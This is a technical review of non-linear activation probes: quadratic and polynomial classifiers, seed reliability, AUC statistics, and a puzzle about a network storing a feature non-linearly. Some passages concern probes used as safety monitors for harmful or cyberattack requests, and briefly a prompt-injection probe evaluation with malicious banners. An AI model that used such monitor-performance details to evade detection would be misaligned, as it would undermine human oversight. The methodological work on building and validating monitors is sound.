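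An MLP probe with a similar number of parameters varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.188 and a mean AUC of 0.848. An affine change doesn't affect which functions an MLP probe can compute, so this variation must come from training.

### When a small quadratic term is not enough

Whipp tested low-rank quadratics on a harder target, the feed-forward blocks of transformers, which process each token's activation separately. For 36 blocks in three small language models, Whipp calculated the best linear approximation of each block's output and trained 16 products to predict what remained. The median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. In one block, the linear fit left 61% of the variance unexplained, and the products explained less than half a percentage point more.

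The result shows that a non-linear function need not be nearly quadratic. Even in the one model that multiplies features explicitly, most blocks were not well described by a few products. But each target was an output of 768 numbers, so the result does not show how often a probe for a single yes/no property would need something other than a quadratic.

Whipp also found that an undertrained linear baseline can make a quadratic term look more useful than it is. On one GPT-2 block, a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps had an R² of about 0.25, but the exact least-squares linear fit reached 0.95. A layer with products reached that level within the same 3,000 steps because its form was easier to train.

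### Polynomials with terms that can be switched off

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a polynomial probe for monitoring harmful requests to language models. They call it a *truncated polynomial classifier*, because the user can stop after any degree. For a highest degree n, the score is

s(x) = b + w·x + Σᵣ λᵣ⁽²⁾(uᵣ⁽²⁾·x)² + … + Σᵣ λᵣ⁽ⁿ⁾(uᵣ⁽ⁿ⁾·x)ⁿ,

where each sum runs over R directions and the numbers in brackets show which degree the weights belong to. Stopping at degree one gives an ordinary linear probe, degree two adds R squares, degree three adds R cubes, and so on.

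Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one degree at a time. They fit the linear probe first and freeze it, then train the squares to improve on its predictions, freeze those too, and repeat for each higher degree. If they trained the whole polynomial at once, the lower-degree terms might work only in combination with the higher ones, and switching the higher ones off could make the probe much less accurate. Training in stages makes each shorter version a working classifier, and the linear version is the same probe a researcher would otherwise have trained.

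A user can choose one degree for all inputs or let the probe stop early on clear ones. To allow early stopping, the user sets a threshold τ. With τ = 0.2, the probe stops as soon as its estimated probability of harm is at most 20% or at least 80%, and otherwise it adds the next degree. Clear inputs then take no more compute than they would with a linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues' full classifier uses R = 64 and a highest degree of five. For activations of 5,120 numbers, each added degree would require 327,744 parameters, and the whole probe would have about 1.3 million. That is 257 times as many as the linear probe, but only about a tenth as many as the full quadratic.

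They describe the classifier as more interpretable than an MLP probe because its score splits exactly into contributions from combinations of activation entries. At degree two, the contribution from entries i and j is

cᵢⱼ = 2 × (λ₁u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + … + λ_R u_Rᵢu_Rⱼ) × xᵢxⱼ.

Oldfield and colleagues illustrate this with a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb, given to Google's language model Gemma 3 27B. The degree-two score was 18.11, which is clearly harmful. The largest contributions shown from single pairs of entries were only about 0.005 each, less than 0.03% of the total. The explanation is exact, but it is spread across more than 12 million pairs, far too many for a person to follow. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and not obviously legible, and suggest penalising the number of interactions or using inputs that are easier to interpret.

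Lee and Kondor's argument points to another difficulty, which is that these contributions depend on the chosen coordinates as well as the probe. A change of coordinates redistributes them among different pairs without changing the score. Diagonalising the degree-two part avoids this dependence for rotations, and with R = 64 it leaves at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues to inspect. The cubes and higher powers generally have no equivalent decomposition into perpendicular directions.

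## Defining reliability across random seeds

A small probe is worth interpreting only if training finds it reliably. The AUC of Lee and Kondor's small MLP probe varied so much between training runs that someone who trained it only once could have concluded that the property was easy to decode or that it was barely present.

### What can change between runs

Researchers use "seed" for several sources of variation. For a probe on a frozen network, chance can affect the probe's initial weights, the order of the training examples, the split of the labelled examples into training and test sets, and which test examples the researcher collected. Initial weights and data order affect only training, so a researcher can retrain with new ones and keep a good result. The split and the test sample affect how far the measured AUC is from the AUC on all possible examples, and retraining on the same data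 does not reduce that error.

Published figures differ in what the seed controls. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of signals for checking a language model's reasoning, the seeds set the initial weights of MLP probes, and the spread in AUC was 0.003 to 0.014. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), three seeds control the train-test split. The standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 language models, but it reached about 0.20 for two models when the probe was applied to a different dataset. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports ten seeds for a control with random probe directions. Each seed also draws a new test set, so the spread reflects changes in both the directions and the test set.

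Studies commonly report three seeds, as *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) does. The study fine-tuned one copy of a language model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then used a linear probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. For Gemma-2-2B, the three seeds gave a mean AUC of 0.9961 on questions from a second dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.0022 and a range from 0.9944 to 0.9987. The language model itself was fine-tuned again for each seed, which is a more demanding test than retraining only the probe. Zolfaghari concludes that the result was stable across seeds. However, on reworded versions of the original questions, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.57 for all three seeds, so stability across seeds on one set of questions does not show that a probe will work on another.

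Runs with the same seed can still give different results. *Auditing the Judge* reports differences of about 0.002 in AUC between otherwise identical runs, because parallel threads can add numbers in a different order and round differently. The language model's activations can also shift slightly with the batch size (the number of inputs it processes at once) and arithmetic precision. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 linear and MLP probes under one combination of these settings and tested them under others. On activations from the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points.

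Khatri also repeated all the probe training with the same seed and got exactly the same accuracies, but notes that this doesn't show how much a different seed would change them. A very unreliable probe could be just as reproducible, because if training gets stuck at an AUC of 0.75 with one seed, it will get stuck there every time that seed is used.

### Why logistic regression hardly depends on the seed

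Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a score s(x) = w·x + b, it minimises

J(w, b) = average of log(1 + exp(−y × s(x))) + (λ/2) × (w·w).

The first term is the loss on the training examples. The second, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. J is convex, meaning that its value halfway between any two settings of w and b is at most the average of its values at those settings. The penalty makes it strictly less than the average whenever the two settings have different w. If two different w both minimised J, the point halfway between them would therefore give a lower J, which is impossible, so only one w minimises J. The best b is also unique as long as the training set contains both classes. Every run that trains to convergence therefore arrives at the same probe, wherever it started.

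The same holds for a full quadratic probe. If we replace x with a longer list that also contains all the squares and products of its entries, the score is still a weighted sum of fixed numbers, and J is still convex. This doesn't hold for low-rank quadratic probes, which learn the directions they multiply together.

The guarantee depends on the penalty. Without it, a linear probe that can separate the training examples keeps lowering its loss by making its weights larger, so it never reaches an optimum. Any parts of w that don't affect the training scores also keep their random starting values, as they do in an MLP probe.

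The guarantee also holds only if training reaches the optimum. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe with settings that Google DeepMind had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. Its median AUC on a collection of public classification datasets was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Choosing the best seed raised the linear probe's AUC by 0.014, more than for any other probe type. A linear probe that reached its optimum would have gained almost nothing, so a clear seed effect in a linear probe suggests a problem with the training.

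### How a narrow MLP probe gets stuck

MLP probes have no such guarantee. In the three-cluster example, with positives at u = 0 and negatives on both sides, a probe without biases gets stuck at an AUC of 0.75 if all its units start out facing the same way. The negatives behind the units produce no gradient to turn them around. The negatives in front do affect the units, but training can lower those negatives' scores by making the output weights negative, without turning any unit around.

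This suggests an idealised model. Assume that each of the k hidden units starts on a random side, left or right with equal probability, and never changes side. Assume also that training always finds good output weights. All the units face right with probability (½)ᵏ and all face left with the same probability, so the chance of covering both sides is

success rate = 1 − 2 × (½)ᵏ = 1 − 2^(1−k).

A probe needs at least two units to solve the task, but with two it succeeds in only half the runs. With five units it succeeds in 93.8% of runs and with six in 96.9%, so a researcher who wants a success rate of at least 95% needs six.

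The model leaves out several things that happen in real training. A large step can carry a unit's incoming weight across zero and turn the unit around. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Polarity is all you need to learn and transfer faster*, found that weights in image classifiers do change sign during ordinary training, mostly in the early stages. Biases provide another way out, since two units that both face right can solve the task if one of them has a bias:

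ReLU(u + 1) − 2 × ReLU(u) is 0 at u = −1, 1 at u = 0 and 0 at u = +1.

Both would make real success rates higher than the model's. But in the model, every unit already lies along the right direction, while real training must first find that direction in an activation with thousands of entries.

The required width also grows with the number of regions that units must cover. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studies a task with clusters in all four quadrants of a plane, where a network does better if at least one unit starts by pointing into each quadrant. If each unit's starting quadrant is random, four units cover all four quadrants in 9% of runs, ten units do so in 78%, and at least 16 units are needed to exceed 95%.

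### Measured success rates on XOR

In an early version of *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) measured success rates for a closely related task, XOR, which is the same as the calculator's "odd sum". They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units 1,000 times at each width, starting from small random weights and zero biases. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a correct boundary between the classes and the percentage that reached zero loss, next to the idealised model for the three clusters.

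| Hidden units | Idealised model (%) | Correct boundary (%) | Zero loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
| 6 | 96.9 | 92.5 | 76.8 |
| 8 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 92.9 |

The model's prediction is almost exact at width two, but this may be a coincidence because the two tasks differ and these networks had trainable biases. At larger widths, the actual failure rate falls more slowly than the model predicts. With six units, the success rate is below 95%, and with 1,000 runs the gap is too large to be chance. Eight is the smallest tested width that meets the 95% threshold.

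The last two columns come from the same networks. With two units, 49% of runs succeed by one criterion and 18% by the other, so the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. AUC would give the same result as the more lenient criterion, because a network that puts all four points on the correct side also ranks them correctly.

Other work on XOR supports the explanation based on starting positions. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) proves that a minimal network on an XOR-type task gets stuck in a local minimum with probability at least 0.75. In that network, two units can only raise the score and two can only lower it. The network can succeed only if the units in each pair start facing opposite ways, which happens with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Even Frankle and Carbin's two-unit networks did better, probably because training could also adjust their output weights.

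Wang and colleagues came even closer to the idealised model by forcing every weight to keep its random initial sign throughout training. On XOR with three irrelevant inputs added, these networks needed 15 hidden units for a success rate above 99%, both in theory and in simulation. In theory, a network with three hidden units and unrestricted signs could solve the task every time. The three-cluster model reaches 99% at eight units, so requiring every sign to be right roughly doubles the width needed.

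The same pattern appears in tasks other than XOR. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained small networks to predict how a grid of cells changes under simple rules. Networks of about the minimum size that can represent the rules rarely learned them, and consistent success took substantially more parameters. Changing the sign of one initial weight could make training fail.

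Frankle and Carbin also found a way to get a small network reliably. They trained a network with ten hidden units, removed the two least important, reset the rest to their original starting weights and trained again, repeating this until two units were left. This produced a correct boundary in 91.5% of runs, compared with 49.1% for two-unit networks trained from scratch. The method is attractive for someone who wants to interpret a probe, because the wide network is needed only during training. However, the test was very easy, with only four data points, and the study did not apply the method to probes.

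### Four ways to define reliability

Most papers summarise their seeds by a mean and a standard deviation. The following AUC values are invented. Two probes, A and B, each have ten seeds:

- **A:** 0.88, 0.89, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.92
- **B:** 0.75, 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 1.00

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Standard deviation | 0.012 | 0.117 |
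| Worst seed | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Second-worst seed (a low quantile) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Success rate at AUC ≥ 0.85 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Success rate at AUC ≥ 0.95 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The means are identical, but no run of B scored near 0.90. Its runs form two clusters, one of stuck probes and one of nearly perfect ones. The standard deviation shows that B varies more but not how. "0.900 ± 0.117" suggests a range from 0.78 to 1.02, which extends past the maximum AUC of 1 and includes a wide gap where no run scored.

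We should expect clusters like these when training gets stuck. In the idealised model at width two, every run ends at 0.75 or 1.0, and the mean is 0.875. An informal forum post, *investigating basin volume with xor networks*, reports that failed XOR runs in real training also clustered at 75% accuracy, and all of them had learned roughly the same boundary. Lee and Kondor's mean AUC of 0.848 and standard deviation of 0.188 may also come from clustered runs, since AUC can't exceed 1.0 and such a large spread requires some very poor runs.

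Averaging over datasets can hide just as much variation across seeds. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports its main results from a single seed and supports this with a check on five seeds. When the test task differed from the training task, one probe's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three. The paper treats the drop as evidence that its single-seed results are reliable. But averaging three independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.06 anyway. A probe trained for any one of the datasets may still be just as unpredictable.

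Reporting the worst seed's result makes sense when a bad probe could do harm, but that result depends on how many seeds a researcher runs. If 5% of runs fail, the chance of at least one failure is 23% with five seeds and 64% with 20, so researchers who run more seeds tend to report a worse figure.

A low quantile doesn't have this drawback. The 5th percentile, for example, is the AUC that 95% of runs reach or exceed, and adding seeds doesn't change it on average once there are enough to estimate it. It can also be stated as a success rate, since a 5th percentile of at least 0.95 means that at least 95% of seeds reach an AUC of 0.95.

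The success rate is the easiest of these measures to work with, because each seed either passes or fails and exact statistical methods exist for counts of passes. Its weakness is that it depends on the threshold. In the table, probe A succeeds on every seed at a threshold of 0.85 and on none at 0.95, whereas probe B has the same success rate at both. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make either probe look better, so the threshold has to be chosen beforehand. Reporting each seed's value also makes sense, since the values fit on one line and let readers apply their own threshold.

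### How many seeds are enough

Suppose that all n seeds pass. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Seeds, all passing | 95% lower limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

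A probe that passes on five out of five seeds could therefore still fail almost half the time. Zolfaghari's three seeds, all with an AUC above 0.99, can't on their own rule out a success rate as low as 37%.

If some seeds fail, the lower limit is the success rate that would give at least the observed number of passes 5% of the time. For B's six passes out of ten, it is 0.30. Showing a success rate of at least 95% takes 59 seeds with no failures, 93 with one failure, or 124 with two. The calculation assumes that the seeds were not selected by their results. Running seeds 0 to 58 meets this assumption, but the calculation is invalid if someone discarded bad seeds to get the 59.

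Using this many seeds is practical because a small probe usually trains quickly on stored activations. The language model has to process each input only once, no matter how many probes use its activations. Kramár and colleagues trained every type of probe in their main comparison with 100 seeds.

### More seeds do not replace test examples

An AUC measured on a finite test set has an error of its own. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used estimate of its standard error in 1982. For an AUC of A, measured on P positives and N negatives,

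SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two random positives both score above the same negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive scores above two negatives. They enter the formula because pairs that share an example are not independent.

For an AUC of 0.95 with 20 positives and 20 negatives, the standard error is 0.036. Raising the negatives to 200 lowers it only to 0.034, because the 20 positives still limit the precision. With 500 of each, the standard error falls to 0.007.

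All the seeds in an experiment usually share one test set. If the sample happens to be easy, it is easy for every seed. The error of the mean AUC is then approximately

√(SE² + σ²/n),

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and n is the number of seeds. Only the second term shrinks as seeds are added. The table uses an AUC of 0.95 and σ = 0.02.

| Seeds | 20 positives, 20 negatives | 100 of each | 500 of each |
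|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.007 |

Running a hundred seeds on the smallest test set gives a less precise result than running one seed on the largest. The formula treats the test-set error as the same for every seed, which is nearly true if probes trained with different seeds learn similar functions.

The same problem affects success rates. A probe might have a true AUC of 0.94 for every seed, so its success rate at a threshold of 0.95 is zero. On a lucky sample of 20 positives and 20 negatives, all 59 seeds might still have a measured AUC of 0.96 and pass. The lower limit of 0.95 on the success rate would then be correct for that test set but not for the property in general.

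The prompt-injection study described earlier had only 20 positive test examples. For its comparison of malicious with meaningless banners, where the AUC was 0.489, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.67. Li and colleagues obtained a similar interval by resampling whole browsing sessions. That method is better there because the formula assumes independent examples, and steps from the same session are not independent. Li and colleagues also point out that their intervals account for variation in the test sessions but not in the train-test split or the training of the probe.

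### A rule for choosing the width

A researcher can combine these points into a procedure for finding the smallest reliable probe:

1. Choose the AUC threshold and the required success rate before training anything, for example an AUC of 0.95 in at least 95% of seeds. Fix the training settings too, since a different learning rate can change the success rate at every width.
2. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets. Make the test set large enough that the standard error of the AUC is small compared with the differences that matter.
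3. Try regularised logistic regression, first on the activation itself and then, if the activation is short enough, on its squares and products. These need only one run each.
4. If neither reaches the threshold, train MLP probes of width 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the same number of seeds at each width, and count the passes on the validation set.
5. Take the smallest width that meets the required success rate.
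6. Train that width again with fresh seeds, measure the AUC on the untouched test set, and report the number of passes with its lower limit.

Step 6 needs fresh seeds because step 5 tends to select widths that passed by luck. The idealised model shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the chance that a given width passes when every seed has to succeed.

| Width | True success rate (%) | Passes 5 of 5 (%) | Passes 59 of 59 (%) |
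|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 51 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 96.9 | 85 | 15 |
| 8 | 99.2 | 96 | 63 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 99 | 89 |

If a researcher tries widths 2, 3, 4 and 5 with five seeds each, there is a 90% chance that at least one width passes, even though none has a true success rate that reaches 95%. With 59 seeds per width, that chance falls to about 2%.

The last column also shows that width six will usually fail a strict check even though it meets the 95% target, because its true success rate is only just above 95%. Allowing two failures in 124 seeds raises the chance of passing from 15% to 25% for width six, and from 63% to 93% for width eight. In practice, requiring proof of a 95% success rate leads to a probe that succeeds about 99% of the time and is somewhat wider than the smallest one that meets the target.

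If the chosen width fails in step 6, the researcher can try a larger one, but the test set has already been used. Confirming the larger width needs new test data, or at least a clear statement that this is the second attempt.

### Keeping the best of several runs

The rule above asks how often one run succeeds. A researcher can also train several probes and keep the one that does best on the validation set. If single runs succeed with probability p and the validation set can tell successes from failures, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability

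1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At Frankle and Carbin's success rate of 49.1% for two-unit networks, five attempts have a 96.6% chance of producing at least one success. That is nearly as good as the 98.5% rate for a single ten-unit network, and the final probe has only two units to interpret. Restarts are therefore an alternative to extra width when transparency matters. The whole procedure of training five probes and keeping the best then has to be reliable, which a researcher would confirm by repeating it with fresh seeds and counting how often the selected probe passes.

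Selecting the probe with the highest validation score makes that score biased upwards. If 20 probes all have a true AUC of 0.95 and their validation scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.969 on average. The bias is smaller when the same easy or hard examples shift all the probes' scores together, but an unbiased estimate of the selected probe's AUC still requires new data.

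Kramár and colleagues measured how much selecting the best seed improves a probe. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each type of probe, they ran 100 seeds, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and compared its test loss with that of the median seed. The loss was a weighted average of error rates. Selection lowered test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003, compared with a gap of nearly 0.04 between the linear probe and the best architecture.

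However, selecting a seed did not always help. It cut the test loss from 0.076 to 0.045 for one architecture but raised it slightly for another, from 0.084 to 0.086. The selected seed often did much worse on the test set than the best seed. A likely reason is that the test set contained kinds of prompt that the validation set lacked, including very long ones and attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

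Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B on public datasets. Choosing the best seed raised the AUC by 0.011 on average, while the best architecture improved on the linear probe by 0.109, from 0.824 to 0.933. They conclude that practitioners should prioritize architecture over seed tuning, but they also recommend trying several seeds.

The 0.011 is the most that selection could have added, because the best seed was chosen by its test score. The 0.109 is inflated by the poorly trained linear probe. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, the architectures from an automated search were ahead by only 0.031 on average, which is about three times the gain from choosing the best seed, rather than ten times. The architectures also differed in how they combined activations from many tokens, so not all of the gain came from non-linearity.

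The small seed effect in these probes, whose hidden layers were 100 units wide, does not carry over to narrow probes. At 100 units, a run in which every unit starts on the wrong side is extremely unlikely. With only two units, changing the seed can change the AUC from 0.75 to 1.0.

Selection also complicates comparisons between architectures, because each reported result is the best of many. Kramár and colleagues handled this by resampling from their 100 seeds. They repeatedly drew a new set of 100 for each of two architectures, selected the best of each by validation loss, and counted how often one beat the other on test loss. Their chosen probe beat both linear baselines every time. It beat the best result of the automated search 51% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is better.

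### Whether seeds should agree on the solution

Probes trained with different seeds can reach the same AUC in different ways. Requiring them to have the same weights would be too strict, since different weights can compute the same function. According to *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025), even a network with two hidden units has infinitely many sets of weights that effectively solve XOR.

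It is more useful to check whether probes trained from different seeds compute the same function, which the AUC doesn't measure. If two probes each misclassify 5 of 100 test examples, they may disagree on none or on as many as ten. Similarly, when Khatri compared the same probe under different batch sizes and precisions, the change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Khatri recommends reporting agreement example by example. Researchers can do the same for seeds by reporting the share of examples on which the successful probes' verdicts differ, in addition to comparing how the probes rank new examples.

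How much agreement is necessary depends on what the probe is for. A probe that flags harmful requests only has to get the answers right, so disagreement on a few borderline cases may be acceptable. Disagreement matters more when people read the probe to learn how the network arranges a property. In the three-cluster example, −|u| and ReLU(u + 1) − 2 × ReLU(u) both have an AUC of 1.0. Someone reading the first would describe a distance from zero, the same on both sides. The second is flat up to u = −1, rises to a peak at zero and then falls without limit. The data support what the two descriptions share, a peak in the middle, but the rest of the shape depends on the seed.

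Averaging the scores of probes trained with different seeds makes the result steadier but the probe larger. The average of five width-two probes is a single probe of width ten, so someone interpreting it has to understand ten units instead of two.

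## A small network with a known non-linear feature

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* asked entrants to find the one feature that a small network stores non-linearly. The network takes a short text and answers eight yes/no questions about it, such as whether it mentions a food or is phrased as a question. A frozen sentence encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer MLP turns those into eight probabilities. The activation at one hidden layer, which the puzzle calls layer L, has 64 numbers. A linear probe can find a direction there for each of the eight features except "country". Entrants also had to explain how the layer represents country and then train a network with an even stranger representation.

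BlueDot lists more than 100 correct submissions, but the measurements come from informal forum posts by a few entrants, and these include little information about variation across seeds. BlueDot built the network to pose this problem. The case is useful for testing whether a probe can recover a non-linear feature and whether the network uses what the probe found, but it doesn't show how often ordinary networks store features this way.

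### From one number to a quadratic probe

*One axis and two features*, which reported the AUCs of 0.487 and 0.987 for country, tested simple explanations first. For each of the other seven features, a linear probe had an AUC of at least 0.995, and an MLP probe's AUC was within 0.001 of the linear probe's. The table shows the scores tried for country and the number of parameters fitted to the country labels.

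| Score for country | Parameters fitted to country labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 65 | 0.487 |
| Length of the activation (shorter means country) | 0 | 0.79 |
| Quadratic probe on 2 principal components | 6 | 0.86 |
| Quadratic probe on 8 principal components | 45 | 0.973 |
| Dominant eigenvector of that probe alone | taken from the 45 | 0.944 |
| Quadratic probe on about 12 principal components | 91 | 0.99 |
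| Square of the projection on the "food" direction | 0 | 0.976 |
| MLP probe with one hidden layer | – | 0.987 |

Before the quadratic probes, the write-up tested whether country texts form a single cluster by assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation. The accuracy was 0.495, and the write-up concluded that country texts have no common centre. That doesn't follow, because the points equally far from two averages form a flat boundary, which makes this test a linear classifier. It fails whenever all linear probes fail. For example, it would fail if country texts formed a ball inside a shell of other texts, because both groups would have the same centre.

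The length of the activation did better, with an AUC of 0.79, so country texts tend to lie closer to the origin. The eigenvalues of the quadratic probe on eight principal components give the weight of each direction. They were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and +0.70. The first is more than three times the size of the next, and its eigenvector alone reached an AUC of 0.944. Since this eigenvalue is negative, the score falls as a text moves away from zero in either direction along the eigenvector.

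That eigenvector is about 29 degrees from the direction a linear probe uses for food (a cosine of 0.874). Squaring the food projection gave an AUC of 0.976 for country. On this account, the sign of one number encodes whether a text mentions food, and its magnitude encodes whether the text mentions a country. The two labels are close to independent, since 365 of the 746 country texts also mention food, compared with 386 of the other 754.

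The food result is strong evidence because nobody fitted that direction to the country labels, so overfitting to them can't explain it. The difference between 0.976 and the quadratic probe's 0.973 is too small to interpret, since the standard error of such an AUC would be about 0.004 with 1,500 test texts.

But the write-up's conclusion that all the information about country is on this axis is too strong. The squared projection orders 2.4% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 1.3% for the MLP probe, so the MLP probe avoids almost half of those errors.

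### Squeezing the probe to two dimensions

Patryk Perduta, who won second place, trained the projection. Perduta's probe reduced the 64 numbers to k weighted sums, then passed them to a small non-linear classifier. Its accuracy was 0.947 with k = 1 and 0.973 with k = 2, the latter slightly above the 0.967 of a probe that used all 64 numbers.

These are accuracies, so they aren't comparable with the AUCs above, even where the numbers match. If a probe classifies 94.7% of each class correctly, its AUC can be anywhere from 0.897 to 0.997, depending on how it ranks examples on the same side of the threshold.

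A trained projection can stretch and skew a plot. Perduta's two directions met at 61 degrees and had unequal lengths, so distances in the raw plot meant little. Perduta replaced them with perpendicular directions of equal length, and the new plot showed four small groups of country texts around the centre, with the other texts farther out behind them. The angle around the centre gives the combination of food and sentiment, and the distance from the centre gives country. A classifier given only the angle had an accuracy of 0.983 on food, 0.980 on sentiment and 0.463 on country.

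Principal component analysis had produced only a shapeless cloud, because the other features also spread the data out.

#### Where the linear copy went

Just before layer L applies its ReLU, a linear probe can still decode country. Almost all of the signal is in 53 of the 64 neurons, which alone give an accuracy of 0.981, compared with 0.476 for the other 11. These 53 neurons have negative values for nearly every sentence, so the ReLU erases the linear copy. The copy that depends on distance from the centre is present both before and after the ReLU, and classifying by that distance gives accuracies of 0.931 and 0.948 respectively.

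Only about 11 of the 64 numbers in layer L's activation therefore vary much. This probably explains why the quadratic probe's AUC levelled off at around 12 principal components. The probes are also effectively smaller, since with 11 inputs an MLP probe of width two has 27 parameters instead of 133, and a full quadratic probe has 78 instead of 2,145. Counting the inactive neurons is easy, and here it would have shown that the full quadratic probe was a reasonable first choice.

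### Checking the plane against the network

Perduta next tested whether the network uses the plane, by changing each activation's position within it and leaving the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving the activations of texts without a country towards the centre flipped 82.1% of the network's country predictions, and moving those of texts with a country outwards flipped 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

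Perduta also placed activations at points across the plane and recorded the network's predictions. The network predicted "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it. This shape may explain why inward moves succeeded less often, because a point at a given distance from the centre can be inside the ellipse in one direction and outside it in another.

In a third test, Perduta gave every text the same average position in the plane. The network's accuracy on country fell to 0.501, so it had no other usable copy of country. Accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. That is surprising for food and sentiment, which the angle in the plane predicts so well, and it means that the network can also read both from outside the plane. Since the network had room for a second copy of food, it is doubtful that it was short of directions, which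 is when *One axis and two features* suggests that networks put two features on one axis.

These interventions are also limited, because moving an activation within the plane can make some of its entries negative, which a ReLU never outputs. The network may respond to such an activation in a way it never does on real text.

#### A plane found without a probe

The plane came from a trained probe, so Perduta used a different method to look for the network's own plane. For each text, Perduta calculated the gradient of the network's country output with respect to the 64 numbers, the direction in which a small change raises that output fastest. This requires neither labels nor a second probe. If the country feature were linear, the gradients would lie roughly along one line, whereas around a bullseye they point towards the centre from every side and fill a plane. Perduta found that 97.3% of the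 variation in the gradients was in two dimensions.

The overlap between this plane and the best probe's plane was 0.757, where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18. Across seeds, the best probes had overlaps of 0.68 to 0.76 and the weaker ones about 0.33. Perduta interprets the weaker probes as tilted views that contain only part of the signal. The probes that predicted country best were also closest to what the network uses, which supports keeping the best of several runs when interpreting a probe.

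The overlaps are less conclusive about whether the probes found the second dimension. The random score of 0.18 matches the root-mean-square cosine between two random planes in 64 dimensions, √(2/64) = 0.177. If Perduta used that measure, a probe that found one of the network's two directions exactly and missed the other completely would score √½ = 0.71. The best probes score close to this, so their overlaps alone do not show that they found both directions.

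The inactive neurons bias the measure the other way, by lowering the overlap. Without weight decay, a probe's weights on neurons that are always zero keep their random initial values, which tilts the plane. A probe could therefore match the network well on the 11 active neurons and still score far below 1 on all 64. Comparing the planes on the active neurons only would be more informative. Random planes would overlap there by about √(2/11) = 0.43.

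### One axis, a bullseye or an XOR

A third entrant described country as a "pure XOR with food". A linear probe's accuracy on country was 0.43 at layer L, compared with 0.99 one layer earlier and 0.96 one layer later. The entrant took the texts that mention food and found the direction that separates country texts from the rest. Projecting the activations of all texts onto that direction, and flipping the sign of the result for texts without food, raised the accuracy at layer L to 0.93.

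*One axis and two features* compared country with the XOR, AND and OR of every pair of the other seven labels. The best of the 63 combinations matched country in 51.2% of texts, no better than chance. This is consistent with the third entrant's XOR, which combines the food label with a position in activation space that is not one of the eight features.

A simplified version of the layer shows how the three descriptions are related. Let x be the position along the food axis and y the position along a second axis that gives sentiment. The positions below are invented, and ± stands for positive and negative sentiment.

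| Text | Position (x, y) | Food sign × x | Size of x | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, country | (2, ±1) | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| No food, country | (−2, ±1) | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Food, no country | (4, ±2) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| No food, no country | (−4, ±2) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

All three scores separate country texts perfectly. The XOR score and the one-axis score are the same function, because the sign of x is the food sign, and multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value. The distance from the centre is a different function, but it ranks these texts the same way.

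Like the two quadratic probes for an odd sum, the functions disagree only where there are no data. At the point (0, 4), the size of x is 0, which suggests a country, but the distance is 4, which suggests none. Perduta's map of the network's answers covers such points and shows a closed ellipse. If the network used only the food axis, the map would show a strip across the whole plane.

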